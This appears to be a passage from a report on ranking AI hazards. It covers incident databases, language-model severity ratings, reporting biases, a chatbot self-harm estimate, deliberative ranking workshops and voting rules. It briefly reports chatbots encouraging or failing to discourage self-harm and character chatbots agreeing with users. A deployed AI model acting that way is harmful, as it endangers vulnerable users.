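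The method also includes scoring rules that compare each completed matrix with what happened. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Within a few years, a health system could use these rules to check its estimates for outages, but checking its estimate for the attack would take far longer.

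## Ranking hazards from incident data

The health system can check its outage estimates against its own logs, but for attacks, bias and wrong advice it needs evidence from elsewhere. Several organisations publish collections of incidents in which AI did harm. A manager could rank the hazards by how many entries each has. That ranking would be based on real events, but would also depend on which events people notice, report and choose to record.

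### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) consists mostly of news articles that contributors submit and editors group into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there actual harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the account? To judge causation, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. They record allegations without trying to establish whether each one is true.

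If a bank clerk stops a scam victim who is about to transfer money, the case counts as a near miss. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked. The database excludes routine outages unless somebody documents serious consequences, and it usually excludes wrong answers that nobody relied on. The health system's $3 million outages might qualify if a journalist described the cancelled appointments, but a ten-minute failure would not. Nobody can therefore use the database to estimate how often chatbots are wrong or AI services go down.

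It also matters whether an analyst counts incidents or reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents with between one and 58 reports each, 4,743 in total. It also found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted only one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and more automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident has caused harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. A "hazard", in the OECD's sense, is an event that could plausibly lead to such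 harm.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Two entries for December 4 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which followed fears that AI would break its cryptography. The OECD also expects the system to mistake many later articles for new events, because it gathers articles about an event for only four days. An entry for December 5 is a warning from the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction, filed as a hazard with "Physical (death)" as its type of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes 499 generative AI incidents, leaves out the OECD's data because of the automated curation and the broad definition of an incident.

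### How language models rate severity

The MIT AI Incident Tracker gives each incident in the AIID a category and a severity level, the two things a ranking most needs. In the version that Mylius described in 2025, a language model first summarised an incident, listed the harms and chose the risk categories. In a second request, the model rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the news articles had led to errors. In spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents.

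The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of the method. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings, which the researchers compared with those of eight language models. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

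That is a low bar, and the comparison is slightly uneven, because a consensus reached after discussion should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt and so be easier to agree with. The models did much worse at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than expected by chance. The researchers then added five clarifications to the instructions, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classification tasks. But they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had revealed the errors. They plan a larger study and will set some incidents aside to check performance. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

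The choice of model also affects how consistent the ratings are. Across three runs on the same incident, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 was 69% consistent.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Even perfect ratings would apply only to the incidents that reach the database. The number of entries for a hazard is roughly:

entries = exposure × harm per opportunity × chance that a harm is reported and recorded

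The first two terms give the frequency of harm, but the third can differ between hazards by a factor of many thousands. Suppose 1,000 health systems each face the four hazards from the example, with the following invented chances of an entry.

| Hazard | Events per year | Chance of an entry | Entries per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on the network | 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 | $12 billion |
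| Wrong advice from a chatbot | 2 million | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | $10 billion |
| Biased screening tool | 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4 | $8 billion |
| Outage of an AI service | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | $6 billion |

Wrong advice has the most entries, followed by outages, attacks and bias. If a famous lawsuit led journalists to report twice as many chatbot mistakes, the entries for wrong advice would double even though the chatbots were no more dangerous.

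Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm has to pass:

1. **Detection:** the harm is noticeable.
2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. **Recording:** somebody makes a record, and it survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
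6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would get through all six. Harm from the biased screening tool could fail at the first filter, because a patient whose cancer the tool missed has no way of knowing that it works better for other groups. If the cancer is found a year later, her doctor may attribute the delay to bad luck, and the case would then fail at the second filter. A hospital that does discover the pattern may keep its audit private to avoid lawsuits.

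A fatal self-driving car crash easily gets into an incident database, because there is a body, a vehicle and usually a regulator's investigation. So does a shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media and forces the company to apologise. Bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance of being recorded. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the problem.

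Slow harms are the hardest to record as incidents because they have no specific date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident data capture sudden and legally visible events more readily than harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Li and colleagues give the gradual loss of human creativity as another example. They still recommend using incident data to guide priorities because the recorded harms have at least happened, but they caution that their 499 incidents probably don't reflect how often each harm occurs.

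Press interest also skews the incident counts. About half of the incidents in the MIT tracker now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share linked to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud probably did increase, but the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams appear so often among its new entries partly because they are prominent in the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings, notes that coverage also leans towards large, English-speaking AI companies.

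OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes. Some make up a growing share of the coverage, some make up a shrinking share, and some come and go. A theme's share can shrink even while the harm grows, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

An analyst who doesn't know what share of each hazard's harms become entries can still work out how low that share would have to be to change the ranking. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which widen as the possible share of unreported incidents grows. In the table above, wrong advice has 100 entries and bias has four. If at least 4% of the harms from each hazard become entries, there can be at most 100 cases of bias, so wrong advice must be at least as frequent. If the share could be below 4%, the counts alone aren't enough to tell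 which is more common. The paper also recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that use AI, and notes that aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while health care AI has nothing as standardised.

### How severity weights decide the order

Counting entries also treats a cancelled appointment and a death as equal. One correction is to weight each incident by its severity. Suppose hazard A has caused 100 incidents at severity level two, and hazard B has caused three at level five, the highest.

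| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Score of hazard A | Score of hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 200 | 15 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

Hazard A scores more than 13 times as high as hazard B with the first set of weights, but only a thirtieth as high with the second. If each level is worth *r* times the one below it, the scores are 100*r* and 3*r*⁴, which are equal when *r* is about 3.2. Hazard B ranks first if a manager thinks each level is worse than the one below by more than that factor. On the financial part of the MIT scale, levels two to four each cover losses 100 times those of the level below, so even tenfold weights may understate the difference in severity between levels.

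*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of harm that uses only the order of the severity levels, not precise figures for how bad each one is. Order alone is enough to rank some pairs. If one hazard has more incidents than another at level one or above, at level two or above, and so on up to level five, it ranks higher under any weights that rise with severity. This test can't rank hazards A and B, because A has more incidents at level two or above and B has more at level five, so someone has to judge how many minor incidents equal a catastrophe.

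Steep weights also make the ranking depend on very few ratings. If a reviewer moved the three level-five incidents to level three, hazard B's score would fall from 30,000 to 300 and hazard A would come first. An error of two levels is within the range Mylius found in his spot-checks. It would be worth having several people read every incident at the top two levels, since there are few of them and they determine the result.

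The tracker rates every incident on 13 kinds of harm, and MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that level one, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. Adding up the levels would therefore give a completely harmless incident 13 points and an incident with one catastrophic harm only 17. Giving level one a weight of zero avoids this but ignores trivial harms. Adding up the number of incidents recorded for each kind of harm would also count some incidents several times, because one event can cause several kinds of harm.

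### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the three terms that a raw count combines. They begin with a four-part "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the health system, the question might be how many of the patients who ask the chatbot about symptoms are harmed each year by following wrong advice.

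The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues divide the evidence into four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes.
- **Tier 2:** an estimate that combines several partial sources.
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts.
- **Tier 4:** no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

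We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure. Incident databases normally provide only a lower limit on harm, since the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number of genuine cases on record.

Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use is becoming more dangerous. Combined with the trend in exposure, this gives four trajectories:

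| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

Comparing two periods cancels out steady biases. If a database catches 1% of harms in both years, each year's count is far too low but the growth rate is correct. The comparison fails when reporting changes, for example after a scandal.

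To rank harms, a manager needs to know the size of each one as well as its trajectory. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a "concentrating" harm that is already widespread may deserve more attention than a small "escalating" one.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example concerns people in the United States who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, whether or not the person is then injured. The example covers two periods, 2024 and 2025.

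The databases were of little help. A language model found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 incidents were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were "composite narratives", general stories about a problem rather than one event. Two of these stories mentioned large numbers of people, which raised the estimated harm from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

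Mengesha and colleagues therefore built a Tier 2 estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to the users of all chatbots in both years. They estimated the number of users from ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the proportion of its users who live in the United States (about 18%). This gave roughly 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

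They also needed the share of conversations that went badly. They estimated from OpenAI's charts that ChatGPT gave undesired responses in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They assumed that other companies' chatbots performed equally well.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
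| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, which is 1.7 divided by 3 (the paper prints the fraction upside down). The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. If the health system's chatbot followed the same path, its expected loss would rise from $10 million to almost $17 million a year. Wrong advice would then replace the attack at the top of the priority list, even though the chatbot's answers had become safer on average.

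Several of the assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI measured undesired responses on "challenging" conversations, and a chatbot probably fails less often in ordinary ones, so 2.4 and 4 million may be too high. ChatGPT is also a poor guide to chatbots that play a character, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Most of the highly publicised suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, so the average for all users could improve without any benefit to the group at greatest risk.

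The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so the fall in harm per exposure mostly reflects a fall in that share and depends little on the number of users. The 60% for 2024 is their assumption. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on one company's evaluation of its own models.

Annual totals also hide what happened during 2025. By the researchers' figures, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Harm had risen and then fallen back to about its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a reversal within a period, but a manager setting priorities for 2026 would want to know about this one.

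### The classifier's probabilities

Because the estimates are so rough, Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how strongly the estimates support each trajectory. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. For the self-harm case, the researchers chose factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation and classified each draw, treating a trend of less than about 5% in either direction as flat.

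The result was 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable. The simulation's results are less divided than these figures suggest. With the researchers' inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The classifier subtracts the second figure from the first, divides the remaining 69% or so between the trajectories and labels everything else unclassifiable. The subtraction deliberately penalizes disagreement about direction, so 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer.

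The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users in 2025, they overestimated harm by the same proportion, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. A better simulation would vary the number of users and the share of bad responses separately. It would probably show less uncertainty about the direction, unless the analyst had serious doubts about OpenAI's percentages.

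### Where the method works and where it fails

Self-driving cars are an easier case because American companies have to report certain crashes to the federal government. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the classifier gave "mitigating" 91%. An analyst who looked only at the number of crashes would have concluded that the problem had nearly doubled. (Neither figure shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.)

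Three other cases were unclassifiable. The first, AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, is similar to the health system's most uncertain hazard. Verizon, which compiles breach reports from many sources, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Across the financial sector, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most victims was unknown, so the fall among large firms may only reflect who contributed data. Exposure is even harder to measure, because attackers don't announce their attempts and firms rarely publish the ones they stop.

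Campaigners had documented only two wrongful arrests a year after facial recognition mistakes, while seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches over several years. State and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts them. The true number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

The third case was investment scams that use deepfakes. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body. Mengesha and colleagues think exposure probably grew faster than harm, but they had no usable count of attempted scams.

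This method is least useful for deliberate attacks, because even an organisation that can count how often people use its chatbot can't count the criminals who considered attacking it.

### Events that have not happened yet

Suppose the health system has gone five years without a crippling attack. A manager might enter a frequency of zero and drop the attack from the list. But a run of five quiet years is quite likely even if attacks are fairly common. If attacks occur at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is:

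P(no attacks) = e^(−λT)

The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For five years, this gives an upper limit of 0.6 attacks a year, so the quiet period rules out only higher rates at that level of confidence. At $1.2 billion per attack, the expected loss could be anything up to about $720 million a year, and the attack could still belong anywhere on the list. The health system would need about 300 years without an attack to show from its own record that attacks happen less than once a century.

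The record barely changes the five specialists' estimates either. Even the specialist who expects an attack every 20 years would give a 78% chance of five years without any, so the record is only weak evidence against her estimate. If the managers initially trust all five equally and update by Bayes' rule, the average frequency falls from 0.0136 to 0.012 attacks a year, and the expected loss falls from about $16 million to $14 million.

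Pooling data across health systems helps much more. If 1,000 similar systems suffered ten attacks in a year, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.8 to 18.4 attacks. The expected annual loss for one system would then be between $6 million and $22 million. That range excludes the most extreme estimates but is still wide enough to rank the attack first or last.

The calculation also assumes that the health systems face independent risks and that every attack becomes public. If 200 of them rely on the same software supplier, one intrusion could affect them all, so a quiet year is much weaker evidence about the next. If only half of all attacks become public, the true rate is twice the reported one. Criminals with new tools may also attack more often next year than they did in the last five years.

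### Insurers' incident indexes

Insurers want the same information because many existing policies may already cover harm from AI without mentioning it or charging for it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They had no common measure of incidents or use, so they built an index of each and compared how fast the two indexes grew from 2023 to 2025.

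The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, safety disclosures from OpenAI, and safety disclosures from Anthropic. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on AI models. Spending has double weight because the other series mainly reflect consumers. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 value.

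Trout and colleagues then removed each series in turn to see whether a single one explained the fall. The ratio still fell each time, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they removed two series at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations, and they attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

These tests show that the decline doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't correct a bias that most of the series share. If underreporting grows, AI will look safer in any combination of series that relies on news. Conversely, a company that spends more on detecting misuse bans more accounts, which raises the incident index even if its service is becoming safer. The series also measure very different things, since a lawsuit alleges that harm occurred, while banning an account may have prevented it.

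The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. Better detection may explain why it didn't fall further. Trout and colleagues describe their overall finding as directional rather than definitive, which seems right for three years of data.

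An insurer could not set premiums from the fall in incidents per use alone, even if that fall were reliable. The total number of incidents still rose, and the worst ones became more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They also estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once, a risk that an index counting incidents one by one does not capture.

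They propose that insurers pool public incident reports with private data from their customers, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. Insurance claims would help a ranking because they put a cost on each event, which news reports seldom do. The health system's outages and attacks would probably lead to claims, but most patients harmed by its screening tool wouldn't file one because they wouldn't know it had harmed them.

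## Group deliberation and combining judgments into one order

The health system's managers have server logs for the outages, specialists' estimates for the attack, and little more than lower limits for wrong advice and bias. Someone has to combine this evidence into one ranking. If a committee simply meets and votes, the result will mostly reflect what its members already thought, and one confident surgeon may have more influence than three quiet nurses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a more careful procedure, the deliberative method for ranking risks, in which everyone works from the same descriptions of the risks.

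### The deliberative method step by step

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that most earlier rankings used widely varying categories and attributes, that their materials didn't help people compare risks, and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. Their remedy splits the work. Experts prepare the descriptions, and members of the public or other groups do the ranking:

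1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes that matter, such as deaths, costs and the quality of the evidence.
3. They write a summary sheet for each risk, always with the same attributes in the same layout.
4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone, by overall judgment.
5. Each participant also judges how much each attribute matters. The organiser calculates the order that those judgments imply, and the participant compares it with the first ranking and revises.
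6. Participants discuss the risks in groups and agree on a group ranking.
7. Each participant ranks the risks alone once more and is free to depart from the group.

Steps 4 to 7 take five to six hours with groups of 8 to 20 people, according to *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a set of slides from the US research organisation RAND. Writing the sheets takes the experts much longer.

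RAND adapted the early steps for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018) say the set of attributes should be complete, free of double counting and as short as possible. They also screened the hazards, partly by whether each one comes from outside the organisations that manage it. This test suits DHS, which deals with hazards such as hurricanes and smuggling, but a hospital that used it would exclude bias in its own screening tool while still including threats from criminals.

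For deaths, injuries and economic damage, RAND's sheets give both the yearly average and the greatest loss in a single episode. The core of the health system's four sheets might look like this, using the figures from the earlier example and a typical event in place of the worst one:

| Attribute | Attack | Wrong advice | Biased tool | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost per year | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
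| Healthy years lost per event | 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Money lost per year | $10 million | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Money lost per event | $1 billion | $2,000 | $0 | $2 million |
| Patients with worse care because of their group | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Quality of evidence | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Suppose a nurse manager reads the sheets and ranks the attack first and bias last, but her weights on the attributes imply the order bias, advice, attack, outage. The method doesn't treat either ranking as the right one, so she can revise either. If she had been thinking about a ransomware story in the news, she may move the attack down. If she realises that her weights ignored the danger of a single loss that closes the hospital, she may correct the weights instead.

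### Tests with risk managers and the public

Florig and colleagues built a test bed of 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, used it with 218 risk managers. The rankings by overall judgment and by weighted attributes agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups. Participants were highly satisfied with their groups' decision process and its results. Different people and groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most.

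That last result is less surprising if a risk that scores badly on one attribute tends to score badly on the others, because then almost any weights give the same order. In the health system, however, the biased tool causes the greatest loss of health and no loss of money, so a disagreement about weights can easily change the order.

Morgan and colleagues found less consistency between the two kinds of ranking, and less agreement among participants, for a set of "high-variance" risks. The health system's attack has high variance by almost any definition, so the evidence for the method is weaker for the kind of hazard the managers most need help with.

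In the homeland security trial, 26 members of the public in three groups ranked ten hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic influenza, oil spills and cyber-attacks. RAND measured agreement by the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Between the first and final rankings, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group, from 0.44 to 0.54 in the second and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. In an earlier test on health and safety risks, it rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

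People might agree more because they have learned something or because they dislike being the odd one out. In a regression, both the group ranking (coefficient 0.66) and the participant's own first ranking (0.36) helped predict the final one. So participants didn't simply copy the group, but the regression can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the openness of the discussion 5.2 and how strongly they would approve of DHS using the rankings 4.5. These ratings are favorable, but they may be inflated because participants had just spent most of a day on the task.

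### The comparison with a national survey

RAND also had a nationally representative online panel of 528 Americans rank the ten hazards after reading a short summary and a table of data. In the table below, 1 is the highest possible concern and 10 the lowest.

| Hazard | Average rank, workshops | Average rank, survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 3.4 | 6.0 |
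| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist explosive bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Cyber-attack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Bombings ranked first in the survey and sixth in the workshops. The workshop order also followed the data on the sheets much more closely. Its correlation with a ranking by average deaths per year was 0.83, compared with 0.35 for the survey order. For average economic damage, the correlations were 0.87 for the workshops and 0.14 for the survey. Survey respondents who had been exposed to a hurricane ranked hurricanes about three places higher than other respondents did.

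The published version of the comparison, *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), concludes that the deliberative method produces more informed rankings with less evidence of bias. The evidence favours the workshops, but it should be discounted a little for three reasons. The workshop participants were volunteers who did not represent the country. The survey ran from May 6 to May 21, 2013, starting three weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing, which probably raised concern about bombs. Testing how well rankings correlate with the sheets also rather favours the workshop participants, who had spent hours studying those sheets.

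It is also debatable whether extra concern about deliberate harm is a bias. A hospital manager could know that outages and attacks cost the same on average and still think a ransom attack on patients' records is worse than a server failure. If she still holds that view after thinking about it, it's a value, and the ranking should reflect it.

### Tests in China and with AI

Most of the early tests were in the United States. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China, where people might defer more to technical experts or doubt the point of public participation. Five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards drawn from one city's regulatory programmes. The two kinds of ranking were consistent, agreement increased during the exercise, and participants were satisfied. There were hints of cultural differences,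 but none substantially affected the measures of validity. With only about 40 participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a use of the full method on AI hazards. The 28 threats and hazards that RAND and DHS chose in 2018 included three kinds of cyber-attack but not AI.

The closest exercise is a public ranking that used neither the common sheets nor structured group discussion. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, chose between pairs of statements about making AI safe. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, and each statement received a score based on how often it won. The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, with a warning about relying too much on something they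 don't understand. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher on average than those about any specific type of risk. Misuse ranked first among the specific types.

Those results are useful to a company deciding what the public wants from it, and OpenAI had agreed in advance to respond to them. They are less useful for ranking hazards, because the statements mix dangers with remedies. Somebody who prefers "sufficient regulations" to a statement about disinformation may want the regulations because of disinformation. Participants also had no figures on how often each harm occurs. A deliberative ranking of AI hazards would need sheets with such figures, and for many hazards the figure would have to be a very wide range.

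### Three ways to combine rankings

A group that can't agree on an order through discussion needs a rule for combining its members' final rankings. Suppose three of the health system's five managers rank the hazards in the order attack, advice, bias, outage, and the other two rank them advice, bias, outage, attack.

Under the Borda count, each hazard gets one point from each manager for every hazard that manager ranked below it. With four hazards, first place on a manager's list gets 3 points and last place gets none.

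| Hazard | Points from three managers | Points from two managers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Attack | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Biased tool | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Outage | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Wrong advice ranks first. Ranking hazards by their average rank, as RAND's table of workshop results does, always gives the same order as a Borda count, because each extra Borda point corresponds to one place higher on one person's list.

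Majority comparison takes the hazards two at a time and places the one that most managers rank higher above the other. The attack beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it comes first. Borda puts it second because the two managers who disagree rank it last. Which result is better depends on why they rank it last. If they know the network has excellent defences, their low ranking contains information that majority comparison leaves out.

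Borda's weakness is that the order of two hazards can depend on which others are on the list. If the managers remove bias and outages, the attack gets 3 points and wrong advice 2, so their order flips even though nobody has changed their mind about either. A department head who wants more money for the chatbot could therefore propose extra hazards that the two dissenters would place between wrong advice and the attack. Each addition would raise the score of wrong advice relative to that of the attack.

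Mean scores use more information than rankings because they reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose each manager rates every hazard from 0 to 100. If the three give the attack 60 and advice 50, and the two give the attack 10 and advice 80, the means are 40 for the attack and 62 for advice. If the three had given the attack 100 instead, its mean would be 64 and it would rank first. However, managers can sway the result by exaggerating, and averaging assumes that one manager's 60 means the same as another's. Describing what each score means makes the ratings easier to compare, and estimating dollars or events per year helps more.

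### A cycle, and what Arrow's theorem says about it

Majority comparison can also fail to produce any order. Suppose three experts rank three hazards as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Outage | Bias | Advice |
| Expert 2 | Bias | Advice | Outage |
| Expert 3 | Advice | Outage | Bias |

Experts 1 and 3 rank outage above bias, experts 1 and 2 rank bias above advice, and experts 2 and 3 rank advice above outage. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so no hazard ranks first or last. The Borda count also produces a tie, with 3 points for each hazard.

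A chair could put the hazards to a vote in rounds, but the order of the rounds would decide the result. If the first vote is between outage and bias, outage wins and then loses to advice. If the first vote is between bias and advice, bias wins and then loses to outage. The hazard that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can choose the winner.

Such cycles aren't very common. If each of three experts picked an order of three hazards at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Experts who have read the same evidence should agree more often than they would by chance. But a longer list contains many more sets of three, so a cycle somewhere in it is more likely.

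The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that combine the orders of two or more people over three or more options. None of them can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual orders and always gives a consistent group order, without cycles.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group.
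- The group's order of two options depends only on how the members order those two.
- No single member's order always prevails.

Majority comparison can violate the condition about cycles, and Borda the one about pairs, as the managers found when they took two hazards off the list. The managers should choose a rule before anyone sees the rankings, as with the choice between a mean and a median.

The theorem shows only that no rule works for every possible set of orders. Group rankings can still be meaningful, because many real sets cause no trouble. For example, if an odd number of experts rank three hazards and none of them puts one particular hazard last, majority comparison can't produce a cycle. In the table above, each hazard is last on somebody's list. A discussion that convinced everyone that wrong advice is not the smallest problem would be enough to prevent a cycle, even if they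 still disagreed about the rest.

The theorem also does not cover rules that use comparable quantities. If each expert estimates an expected loss in dollars, the group can average the estimates, and its ranking of any two hazards will depend only on the estimates for those two.

For factual questions, combining estimates is usually better than voting. The five specialists' estimates of how often an attack will happen run from once in 20 years to once in 1,000. With the other three losses held at their original values, two specialists would rank the attack first, one would tie it with outages for last place and two would rank it last. A Borda count gives the order advice, bias, attack, outage. The mean of their estimates puts the attack first, because the specialist who expects one every 20 years is predicting losses of $60 million a year. Her ballot shows only that she ranks the attack first,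 so the Borda count can't take into account how far ahead she puts it.

### How certain is a rank?

The health system's list should show that some positions are less certain than others, which numbering the hazards from 1 to 4 doesn't do. If attacks happen 0.001 times a year, the expected annual loss is $1.2 million and the attack ranks last. If they happen 0.1 times a year, the expected annual loss is $120 million and the attack ranks first by a wide margin.

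The managers can report the probability of each rank instead. Suppose they think the true frequency lies between 0.001 and 0.1 and is equally likely to fall in the lower tenfold part of that range (0.001 to 0.01) or the upper one, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With the other losses fixed, the attack still ties with outages, bias and advice at once in 200, 150 and 120 years, so the probabilities are:

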